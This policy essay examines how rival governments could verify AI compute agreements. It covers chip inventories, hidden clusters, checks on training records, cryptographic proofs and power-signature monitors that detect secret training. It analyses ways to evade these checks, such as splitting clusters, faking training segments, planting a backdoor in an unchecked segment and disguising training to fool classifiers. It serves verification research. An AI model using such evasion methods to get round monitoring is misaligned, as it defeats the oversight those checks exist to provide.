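*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, but the industry disputes whether it can work at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a proposed US law "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). Nvidia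 has not confirmed this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law objects that any such mechanism could give hackers a way in. It cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a government backdoor, in which a researcher soon found a serious flaw.

The *Chip Security Act* (2025) originally required location verification on exported chips within 180 days of becoming law. A House committee passed a looser version in March 2026 that allows a year and would let the Commerce Department accept periodic audits instead of location pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits need not be random, so a company that knew the date could move its chips before the auditors came. In early December 2026, Congress was still deciding whether to put the measure into the annual defence bill. The chairman of the Senate Banking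 Committee had just backed including a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions in November, and the licence applications they require would give a verifier another set of records. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers. They also need one to supply data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Any national inventory would miss chips that the country's companies use abroad. A Chinese company, for example, can train a model on chips that never enter China.

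None of these measures would help China check on the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Under a reciprocal agreement, the United States would therefore have to show about seven times as much hardware for counting as China would.

### A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose a government diverts 10,000 chips of the H100 class. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, and large training runs typically achieve about 40 percent of that. Over 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds:

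10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

An H100 draws about 700 watts. If the rest of the server, the network and the cooling double that figure, a cluster of 10,000 H100s draws 14 megawatts, about as much as 12,000 American homes. At $31,000 each, the chips cost a little over $300 million.

Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The hidden cluster could do twice that in a month, which is ten times the limit above which they propose to ban training runs (10²⁴ FLOP). But the largest runs of 2025 probably used several times 10²⁶ FLOP, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ would take the cluster about four years. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and expected more than 10 in 2027. The hidden cluster could therefore produce a capable model, but its owner would not catch up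 with the leading labs through computing power alone.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, is the best public example of what satellite imagery can do. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution images and measured the cooling equipment, which indicates how much heat a building can shed and so how much power its computers can use. Three groups of buildings looked nearly identical, but one had so few cooling towers that it probably held no powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two groups could support 286 megawatts of computing. Water vapour over a tower and blurred fan blades suggested that some of them were running.

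The images showed cooling capacity but not chips, so Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips probably filled the racks. They estimated that the campus was operating about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000. Even though they already knew where the campus was and who owned it, their uncertainty was ten times the size of the hidden cluster.

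A site of 14 megawatts is also smaller than the average Chinese data centre. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 facilities with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, an average of about 24 megawatts each. They note that published estimates of the national total differ by a factor of 15. The hidden cluster would add less than a tenth of one percent to that total.

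| Evidence | What the cluster would reveal | What could conceal it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Cooling equipment, generators and a power line | A factory or ordinary data centre that needs them anyway |
| Thermal images | Steady heat, day and night | Industrial neighbours, or cooling water from a river |
| Power records | About 10 gigawatt-hours used in a month | Private generators, or a grid company that helps the state to cheat |
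| Procurement data | Orders for chips, network switches, transformers and chillers | Front companies, or purchases spread over several years |
| Human sources | Accounts from builders, suppliers and staff | Secrecy, and fear of punishment |

Photographs and thermal images are good for checking the size of a known large site, but poor for finding a small one. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, including the work of intelligence agencies. Power records would be more precise, if the verifier could trust whoever kept them.

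Procurement records have already exposed some diversion. In an American case against employees of the server maker Supermicro, prosecutors argued that one customer had no room to store or use all the servers it was buying, and that most of them went on to China. A verifier could look for the reverse mismatch, such as a building with transformers and chillers for 14 megawatts but no declared use for them. Each of these clues has innocent explanations, but a site with several of them would be a good candidate for a visit.

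The cheat could also split the cluster. Twenty sites with 500 chips each would draw 0.7 megawatts apiece, as a large office building might. Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 chips unmonitored, so the cheat could instead spread the whole cluster across 625 separate rooms of 16 chips each. The chips would have to exchange their results over slower connections, which wastes some of their capacity, though researchers keep improving methods of training across distant sites. More people would also have to keep the secret. Images of buildings are nearly useless against this kind of evasion, so the verifier would have to notice that the chips were missing from the accounts.

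### Huawei's chips and older chips

Nvidia's sales records do not cover the chips that China makes itself. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March. At their figure of 0.76 H100-equivalents per chip, that is nearly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or as much as the smugglers brought in. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips.

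An inspector could count Huawei's chips at the factories that make them, or count the high-bandwidth memory that each chip needs. Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's output. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory is therefore worth tracking separately, at least until Chinese factories make enough of it. However, a foreign verifier would depend on records kept by companies under the authority of the state it suspects, and China would have the same objection to relying on Nvidia's records.

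Owners installed millions of chips before anyone thought to register them, and some of these will never be recorded. The problem becomes less serious as the world's AI computing capacity grows. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If that continues, the chips in use on any given day will provide 30 percent of total capacity a year later and under 3 percent after three years.

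That dilution reassures a government worried about a rival overtaking it. It matters much less under a fixed FLOP limit, because an old chip can still perform as many operations as it did when new, and better training methods make each operation more useful. An agreement that slowed the production of new chips would also slow the dilution.

### Scheduled chemicals or microbes

Like the scheduled chemicals, AI chips come from factories, and in some ways they are easier to track. Fewer companies make them, each chip can carry its own serial number, and chips can't be grown from a sample as bacteria can. But an error in the baseline lasts for years, because a missing chip can be used for one banned model after another until it breaks or becomes too slow to be worth running. A missing tonne of thiodiglycol can supply only one batch of mustard gas, because it is used up in production.

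How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. The table below shows how many hidden chips a secret run would need to finish in a year, and what share they would be of the 2.7 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates for China.

| Size of secret run | Chips needed for a year | Share of the national total |
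|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 40,000 | 1.5 percent |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 0.03 percent |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 0.003 percent |

A verifier would need an inventory about 98.5 percent complete to rule out the largest of these runs. Nobody outside China can come close to that today, but two cooperating governments with access to factory records and a few years to prepare plausibly could. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to account for all but one chip in every 34,000, which is far beyond what any customs service or chemical inspectorate achieves. Chips are therefore enough like scheduled chemicals for counting to work against a secret project on the scale of the leading labs, but a verifier looking for a project that needs only 80 chips would be little better off than one searching for a culture of anthrax.

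## Checking how a model was trained

A complete inventory of a state's chips would show how much computing it could do, but not what it had used them for. Suppose a developer declares the run from the earlier example, in which 10,000 chips spent 17 days training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. A verifier wants to check that the declared data and code produced those weights. Training is a calculation, so anyone with the same inputs can repeat it, whereas inspectors at a chemical plant can't remake last year's output. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so most proposals have the verifier repeat a random sample of it.

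Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how this might fit into a system of inspections. The developer would keep a transcript of each run, containing the training data in order, the settings and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved along the way). At random moments, software built into each chip would save a fingerprint of whatever part of a model was in the chip's memory. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask for the transcript of the run behind each one. A fingerprint that matched no transcript would be evidence of a hidden run.

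Small runs are much harder to catch this way. Shavit calculated that inspectors would have to examine 771 chips a year at an owner with 100,000 of them to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. For a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, they would have to examine 24,300. The plan also needs chips that record their own activity accurately, and a rival may not trust that they do. Most later work has therefore concentrated on the transcript.

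### What the developer commits to

Before training starts, the developer publishes fingerprints, or hashes, of its code, its data and the starting weights. Nobody can reconstruct the data from a hash, so this gives away no secrets, but if the developer later swaps in different data, the hash won't match. For a large dataset, the developer hashes each batch, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. Cryptographers call this a Merkle tree. With 10,000 batches, the developer can later prove that a particular batch was in the set by revealing it along with about 14 hashes.

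The developer has to commit in advance because it is fairly easy to invent a training history for a finished model. The crudest way is to claim that the finished weights were the random starting point. A subtler developer could choose a starting point close to the finished weights, or arrange the data so that each update moves the model towards them.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer be required to calculate the random seed for the training run from the hashes of the whole dataset. The seed then determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single character in the data changes both. A dishonest developer therefore has no efficient way to work backwards from a finished model to a false dataset.

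During the run, the developer logs which batches it used and saves checkpoints, publishing a hash of each. If the example run has 10,000 checkpoints of 200 gigabytes each, they take up 2 petabytes, and several times that with the extra data the software needs to resume training. Saving fewer checkpoints would reduce storage but make each re-run longer. To avoid this, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer repeat a chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints closer together, so that the verifier re-runs only a small part of that segment.

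### Re-running a random sample

The 10,000 checkpoints divide the example run into 10,000 segments of a billion tokens each. Once the developer has committed to all of them, the verifier picks some segments at random. For each one, the developer supplies the starting checkpoint and the batches of data. The verifier checks these against the published hashes, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. This has to happen somewhere that each side trusts the other not to steal from or tamper with, which Scher and Thiergart say is hard to arrange.

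If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, then:

probability of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the segments are false, each check has a 99 percent chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the verifier has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false segment. In the example run, repeating 300 segments takes 3 percent of the original computation, or about five days' work for 1,000 chips. The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of segments that are false, not on the length of the run, so for a run with ten times as many segments, the verifier would repeat only 0.3 percent.

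The best test of this formula comes from Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*. They trained small neural networks and faked some of the runs by skipping the last 10, 30 or 50 percent of the training and filling in the record with copies. With ten checks per run, the formula predicts that 35 percent of the runs missing a tenth of their training will go undetected. The actual share was between 31 and 49 percent, depending on the type of network. The checks caught every run that was missing half its training.

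In the worst group, 22 of 45 fakes passed. The checks missed the false segments in 21 of these, which was bad luck, since they were expected to miss only 30 percent of the fakes. In the other, the verifier checked a false segment, but the first 35 of its 50 steps were genuine and the result was close enough to pass. The formula assumes that every false segment fails when the verifier checks it, so it does not cover this case.

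The developer must also be unable to predict the draws. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the verifier reveals a fixed number of draws during training, a developer can fake everything after the last one without being caught. Each segment must also start where the previous one ended, and the last must end at the released model. Otherwise a developer could submit an accurate training record for one model and release another. *SciCheck* does not yet include this check.

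Even when these conditions hold, the checks are unlikely to catch a small, well-placed change. If only one of the 10,000 segments is false, 300 checks have a 3 percent chance of finding it. One segment might be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when somebody enters a secret phrase. The checks also cover only the segments that the developer declared, so they can't reveal a separate run on other chips.

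The largest network in *SciCheck* had about 500,000 weights, and the example model has 200,000 times as many. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as the original training, mainly because the verifier also trained its own network for comparison. But the random checks took less than 1.5 seconds per run and accounted for most of the detection. Statistical tests of the developer's log alone barely distinguished fabricated runs from genuine ones.

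### What counts as a match

Two honest runs of the same training job seldom give identical weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total depends slightly on the order in which a chip adds the numbers, and that order varies between chips and sometimes between runs. The differences grow as training goes on. A verifier therefore compares short segments and accepts a small error:

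error = distance between the two final sets of weights ÷ distance the weights moved in the re-run

An error of 0 is a perfect match. If the developer never did the training and submitted the same weights for the start and the end, the error is 1. Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance by re-running their own honest training segments. For their image classifier, the tolerance varied from 0.05 to 0.84, and at the higher values a false submission could have a large error and still pass.

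In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead compared gradients, the adjustments the software calculates before it changes the weights. Later training steps can shrink a suspicious difference in the gradients until it hardly shows in the weights. They measured how much gradients from honest training differed across ten GPUs and used this to set a limit on acceptable differences. They then tested the method on language, vision and image-generation models against cheats such as skipping data, using outdated updates and computing at lower precision, and against an attacker who knew the limit and tried to stay within it. None of the attacks succeeded, and checking added 14.3 percent overhead to training.

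The system is meant for a customer who pays a cloud company to adapt an existing model. The customer chooses the data and the training method, and publishes them. A state checking a rival's lab would not know the data or the method, and the lab would not want to reveal them. Su and colleagues also rely on financial penalties to deter cheating and on a committee with an honest majority to judge disputes, and two rival governments would struggle to agree on either.

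False alarms would be a problem too. In the *OVIG* tests, honest work failed less than 0.5 percent of the time when the training set-up stayed the same, and up to 1.1 percent when it changed. If each honest segment had a 0.5 percent chance of failing, 300 checks of an entirely honest run would produce at least one failure 78 percent of the time. An honest run would average 1.5 failures, and a run with 1 percent false segments would average 4.5, so a single failure would prove little. The verifier could repeat the failed segment on several other machines, since a false segment should fail on all of them, while a rounding problem should vary from one machine to another.

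The two sides would need to study such failures before an agreement began. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a verification system, warns that a cheater can blame a mismatch on a malfunction, but that an agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every software bug as a breach.

Developers can also make the calculation exactly repeatable, so that any difference in a rerun is suspicious. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that this slowed the training of a model with 7 billion weights by 1.6 to 8.2 percent on eight H100s. The slowdown may be much greater on large clusters. One common way of dividing a model among chips loses 64 to 89 percent of its communication speed when the chips have to add numbers in a fixed order, and the researchers' proposed solution still needs new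 software.

### Data missing from the record

Re-running training takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues also looked for a test that needs less and that a verifier could apply to every segment. They used the fact that a model is slightly better at predicting text it was just trained on than similar text it was never trained on. This advantage is greatest at the first checkpoint after training on the text, then fades. A verifier can therefore take 1 percent of the data in each segment and test whether the advantage appears at the right checkpoint.

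In a trial on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, the test detected checkpoints that nobody had trained, records spliced together from two runs, and segments in which the developer had skipped some of the declared data. Applying the test to a whole run would cost about 1.3 percent as much as the original training.

This test could not detect extra data, however, because a verifier can't test a model on text it doesn't know about. A rival would worry most about extra data, since a developer could declare medical papers and secretly add code for breaking into computers. Re-running the training did detect extra data when the researchers added 5 percent computer code to a segment of ordinary web text, because the re-run differed from the declared checkpoint by more than the usual variation. But they concede that a developer could still add a modest amount of data to a few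 segments without being detected.

### Network taps and the first pilots

The developer supplies all of this evidence, so a verifier would like something independent to compare it with. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange intermediate results, and a network tap can record that traffic. A device behind the tap hashes the data and gives the verifier only the hashes. When the verifier later picks a moment to check, the developer has to produce data that match the hash and show that the declared job would have generated them.

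*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* notes that operators could add taps to existing data centres, so an agreement would not have to wait for a new generation of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. A developer could then run a secret job but would struggle to get the results out unrecorded. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would put taps between the servers inside the cluster, where the taps can record the training itself, but not the traffic between chips in the same server.

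Engineers still have to settle basic details, such as which part of the network traffic a device should hash. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* lists several options, from whole packets to only the data inside them. The addressing information around the data can differ between two runs, and hashes of the whole packets would then not match even if the data were identical.

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, but its account of the project includes no results. Amodo also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification tools installed on racks of H100s. That team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures, so the site may soon provide better evidence than the developers' own demonstrations.

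Amodo's *Memory Wipes* addresses a smaller part of the problem, which is checking that a server is running only the declared job. A verifier can have the server's memory wiped and then load only what the job needs. The paper puts the time to wipe one of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems at about 24 hours, mainly because the disks are slow to write. Skipping the disks would cut this to an estimated 43 minutes, but a hidden program could then survive on them.

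Analyzing the traffic may be harder than the hardware. Baker and colleagues list as open problems how to tell from a cluster's traffic that it ran only the declared job, and how to spot code and data written to fool a partial re-run. If the declared code itself contains a trick, an honest re-run will reproduce it and the results will match.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace the re-run. The developer turns the calculation into a very large set of equations, commits to the values in them, and produces a short certificate that the equations hold. A false certificate has a negligible chance of passing the verifier's checks. The verifier sees neither the weights nor the data, so the two sides would not need a shared facility for repeating the calculation.

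Producing the certificate takes the most computation. *zkDL* (2023) took less than a second to prove one training step for a network with 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that another system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes per step for an image network. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) estimated that one early proof system would take about 40 times as long as re-running the work and need about 10,000 times as much data.

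| System | What the developer proves | Size of model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One training step | 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10 million weights | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning a small add-on | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The finished model's score on a test | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |

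Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, takes less computation to prove if the developer changes only a small add-on to the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of about 17 to 31 seconds per training step, depending on the size of the add-on. At 17 seconds per step, proving a job of 10,000 steps would take about two days. A laptop could then check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second.

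Proving how a leading model was trained from start to finish is still far from feasible. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that it would multiply the work by about 500,000. At that rate, a 17-day training run would take about 23,000 years on the same chips.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the cost comes from the usual method and can be avoided. Most systems convert the model's arithmetic into a form that suits cryptography and then prove every operation. Their design would instead keep the chips' own arithmetic, have the developer hash intermediate results during training, and prove only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. They estimate this would add about 2 to 10 percent to the developer's training costs, not counting the cost of making the proofs. A first version might be ready in about three years.

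Nobody has built the system, and its designers list 13 unsolved problems. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The large Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are both mixture-of-experts models, so even a working version would not at first cover some models a US verifier would care about.

Liang and colleagues avoid the heavy computation needed to prove how a model was trained by proving only how well the finished model performs on a test. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses some test questions, and the developer proves how well the model answered them. This takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, although the figures cover only the model's main operations. A verifier could use such a proof to check a claim about a model's abilities, but would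 learn nothing about its training data or how much computation its training used.

### What a verified record reveals about purpose

Even if all of this worked perfectly, the verifier would learn only how the developer made the model, but that can still be good evidence of its purpose. A supposed medical model that was trained on a large library of software exploits would be much more likely to come from a cyberweapons programme than from a hospital. Shavit suggests rules that combine several properties, for example that a model trained with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on code must not score above a certain level on a test.

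But examples of software attacks, like much other training data, are dual-use. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* acknowledges that purpose is hard to define in a program and proposes keeping the evidence so that verifiers can re-examine it when they have better software. A cheater would then have to guess which tricks future software might miss. Keeping the evidence should help expose hidden data or disguised code, but it won't help much if the data are exactly what a legitimate developer would have used.

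Fine-tuning is a bigger gap, because it can change what a model is good for after the verified record ends. Training the example model on another 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 novels, would take:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

This is one-millionth of the computing used in the original training, and eight chips could do it in about half an hour. It is far below the 10²² FLOP threshold at which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. In the earlier example of a medical cluster, the 4 percent of computing capacity missing from the monthly accounts would be enough for about 14,000 such jobs.

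Shavit accepts that fine-tuning can cause serious harm and that his system would not detect it. He proposes controlling the creation of the most powerful models, because training them takes many chips and a fine-tuned copy can build only on an existing model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly call the original training run the root of trust for everything derived from it. This is a good reason to verify the original run, but a rival mainly wants to know which of a general model's many uses the owner has chosen.

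Developers could also prove how they fine-tuned a model, and the tools for this are more advanced than those for original training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that secure hardware could attach a "receipt" to a model, recording the data and computation used to produce it. Both methods work only for runs that the developer declares or carries out on monitored chips. Someone who copies the weights to an unmonitored server can fine-tune them there without adding to the record.

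Testing what a model could become is more useful. In some of the tests Shavit proposes, the verifier fine-tunes the model on a particular task. If a few hours of fine-tuning make a coding assistant good at cyberattacks, the verifier knows that the developer could do the same. The two governments would then be limiting what models can do, whatever their owners intend. Many useful commercial models might fail, so each government would have to decide how many of its own it was willing to give up.

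Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. The model attempts a task, such as fixing software, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating it, so inference makes up a quarter of the computation if the developer trains on everything the model generates. If the developer keeps only one attempt in eight, inference makes up nearly three-quarters. Inference usually takes up an even larger share of the chips' time, because chips run less efficiently when the model generates one token at a time.

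In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts at tasks. These attempts don't exist when the run starts, so the developer can't hash them in advance. Choi and colleagues say their method does not apply to reinforcement learning for this reason, and Shavit also leaves the problem open. A developer could still commit to the tasks, the scoring program and the starting weights, and then hash each batch of attempts before training on it. The verifier would have to re-run a sample of the attempts, as well as the training steps, to check that the declared model produced those attempts.

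The scoring program may be the most revealing part of the record, because it shows what the developer wanted the model to achieve. A program that rewards the model for staying hidden in somebody else's network is hard to explain as medical research. Rewarding the model for finding a software flaw and showing that an attack works is more ambiguous, because teams that repair software also need to know whether a flaw is real.

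## Checking how a model is used

Training records do not show how a model is used after training. The same weights can, without modification, answer patients' questions and look for flaws in a power grid's software. A rival who worries about use therefore has to check claims about use. An owner might claim that a particular model is running, that the chips only do inference, that the system produces no more than a stated amount of output, or that its outputs serve a stated purpose. Claims about purpose are by far the hardest to check.

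### Which model is running

Some customers already have reason to ask which model they are using. Researchers in countries where OpenAI or Google do not sell access often buy it from resellers, who say they pass each request to the official model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 such offers from three resellers. Eleven failed a test that identifies a model from its answers to set questions. The model the resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for Google's own service.

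Anyone with ordinary access can run a test like this, but a careful cheat can beat it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a tool that used eight questions to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95 percent accuracy. It also cites research that found such tests unreliable when the substitute closely resembles the original. A cheat can also make detection harder by mixing the two models. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), eight turns of conversation were enough to catch a substitute that answered every turn, but the test caught only about 35 percent of substitutes that answered a random quarter of the turns.

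A verifier who can run the declared model does much better by re-running a sample of its outputs. Language models choose each token partly at random. The model gives every possible next token a score, the software adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest total wins. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them. The verifier feeds the declared model the prompt and the answer together, and calculates at each position:

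gap = highest total − total of the token the operator reported

If the verifier's model would have picked the same token, the gap is zero. Honest runs sometimes differ because of rounding, but usually only where two tokens were nearly tied, so the gap is small. A different model produces larger gaps, which become clear when the verifier averages over enough tokens. Checking also takes little computing, because a model can read a finished answer three to five times faster than it could write it. Re-running 1 percent of a service's output therefore takes about a third of 1 percent of its computing, or less.

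Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, tried this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. In honest runs, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched exactly. They then introduced faults and measured how many tokens the test needed to detect them at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. When they compressed the weights to 4 bits each, a common way to save money, 300 tokens, about a page of text, were enough to tell the compressed model from the real one almost perfectly. A subtler kind of compression took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

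The smallest changes were harder to detect when the verifier and the operator used different chips. In that case, the basic test could not reliably detect a slight increase in the largest model's randomness setting, although it could when both sides used the same equipment. A rival would worry about a copy fine-tuned for cyberattacks rather than a change to that setting. Such a copy might answer most everyday requests exactly as the original would. The experiments covered compression, wrong settings and software bugs, so they do not show how many tokens a verifier would need to detect such a copy.

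With a cryptographic proof, the operator would not have to let anyone else run its model, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to generate the proof for a single token from a model with 7 billion weights.

Re-running shows that the declared model could have written the answers in the log. An operator hiding the use of an undeclared model would leave that model's answers out of the log. Cankaya and colleagues designed their network taps for this problem, since the log would have to match the hashes of everything that entered or left the data centre. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The taps would also scrub the timing and addressing of each packet, because an operator could hide a message there. Re-running the answers limits messages hidden in their wording, since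 the seed leaves the operator little choice of words. Nobody has built the taps yet, and they would work only if inspectors could be sure that no other cable or radio link left the building.

With a complete log, checking a model's identity would be much like checking a chemical plant's samples and accounts.

### Whether the chips only do inference

Training and inference put different loads on a chip because only training calculates how each weight should change and then updates it. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw briefly dips. In a large training cluster, the chips also pause about once a second to exchange results, and their power draw falls by around 30 percent each time. Training needs extra memory for the weight changes and sends distinctive traffic between the chips. The load from inference is less regular because requests arrive at random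 and vary in length.

Scher and Thiergart noted that researchers had used signals like these to recognise what a computer was doing, but never when the operator was trying to hide it. Several groups tested that case in 2026. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used Nvidia chips' own readings of their power, memory and activity. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around a single chip's power cables, so the operator's software could not falsify the readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe with a different kind of test. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the supply to a whole site.

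| Study | Tested on | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of GPU | 98.2 percent classified correctly | 43 to 87 percent of training detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 17 open models on one GPU | 97 percent classified correctly | 48 to 88 percent detected, or at least 98 percent with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | One small model on one GPU | All training detected | At least 99.9 percent detected |
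| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96 percent of training detected in five minutes | 27 percent detected in five minutes, 87 percent in a day |

A classifier that is 98 percent accurate can still give a verifier far more false alarms than real detections when secret training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 99 percent of training but also flagged 3 percent of other work. If 10 chips in a cluster of 10,000 were secretly training, one round of tests would flag those 10 along with about 300 that were not. Repeating the tests would help, unless the other chips were running something that always looks like training.

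The disguise that worked best against both chip-level classifiers was fine-tuning a small add-on to the model and scattering the updates among ordinary inference. Gargiulo and Kulp recovered most of the lost accuracy by looking specifically for the dip in power during an update. Their four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. A company might not accept that slowdown, but Scher and Thiergart think a state could well accept needing twice the time or chips.

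Rahman and Tajdari also let the attacker study the classifier. The attacker could train for four seconds across the boundary between two five-second measurements, so that neither captured much training, or run a copy of the classifier and train only when the copy did not flag it. These tricks evaded detection up to 94 percent of the time, until the researchers retrained the classifier on them. The advantage seems to go to whichever side adapted last, and a state could hold back its best trick until it needed it.

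In Kimpson's method, the verifier records how the chip's current behaves during each kind of declared work and later flags anything that looks different, so the verifier doesn't need to predict how other work might be disguised. In a day of testing, this caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. But the operator controls the chip during the recording and can tamper with it. Adding about 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording was enough to hide one kind of secret training completely, and the monitor raised no false alarms that might have revealed the problem. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, so it could be a weather simulation rather than training.

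A meter for the whole site is much easier to install than thousands of probes, but it can detect only a training run that dominates the site. The test had to ignore the several small training and fine-tuning jobs that always ran in the background of the simulated data centre, so it would miss a fine-tuning job that takes eight chips half an hour. Some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of documents, may also draw power in pulses, as training does, and a battery between the meter and the chips could smooth out the pulses. The most effective disguise in the simulation, varying the amount of work in each training step, escaped detection for a whole day in 13 percent of runs. In a small real experiment, this disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model equally well.

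Even a test that perfectly distinguished training from inference would not resolve the problem of reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Both rely on large amounts of inference. The model in the earlier example, with 100 billion weights and running on 10,000 H100s at 20 percent of their peak speed, could write a trillion tokens in about 28 hours. That text would take up roughly 4 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive, and a second site could train a new model on it. The first site would have done only inference, as declared. An agreement could count the writing of training data as training, but the verifier would then have to find out where the text went and how it was used.

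### How much the system produces

The amount a system produces matters if, for example, two governments agree to limit how many AI agents may work on AI research. It also helps a verifier to test a declared purpose, since a service that claims to answer questions from a few hospitals should not need to write billions of words a day. The calculation resembles the one for thiodiglycol:

unexplained chip-hours = total chip-hours − (declared tokens × FLOP per token ÷ FLOP per chip-hour)

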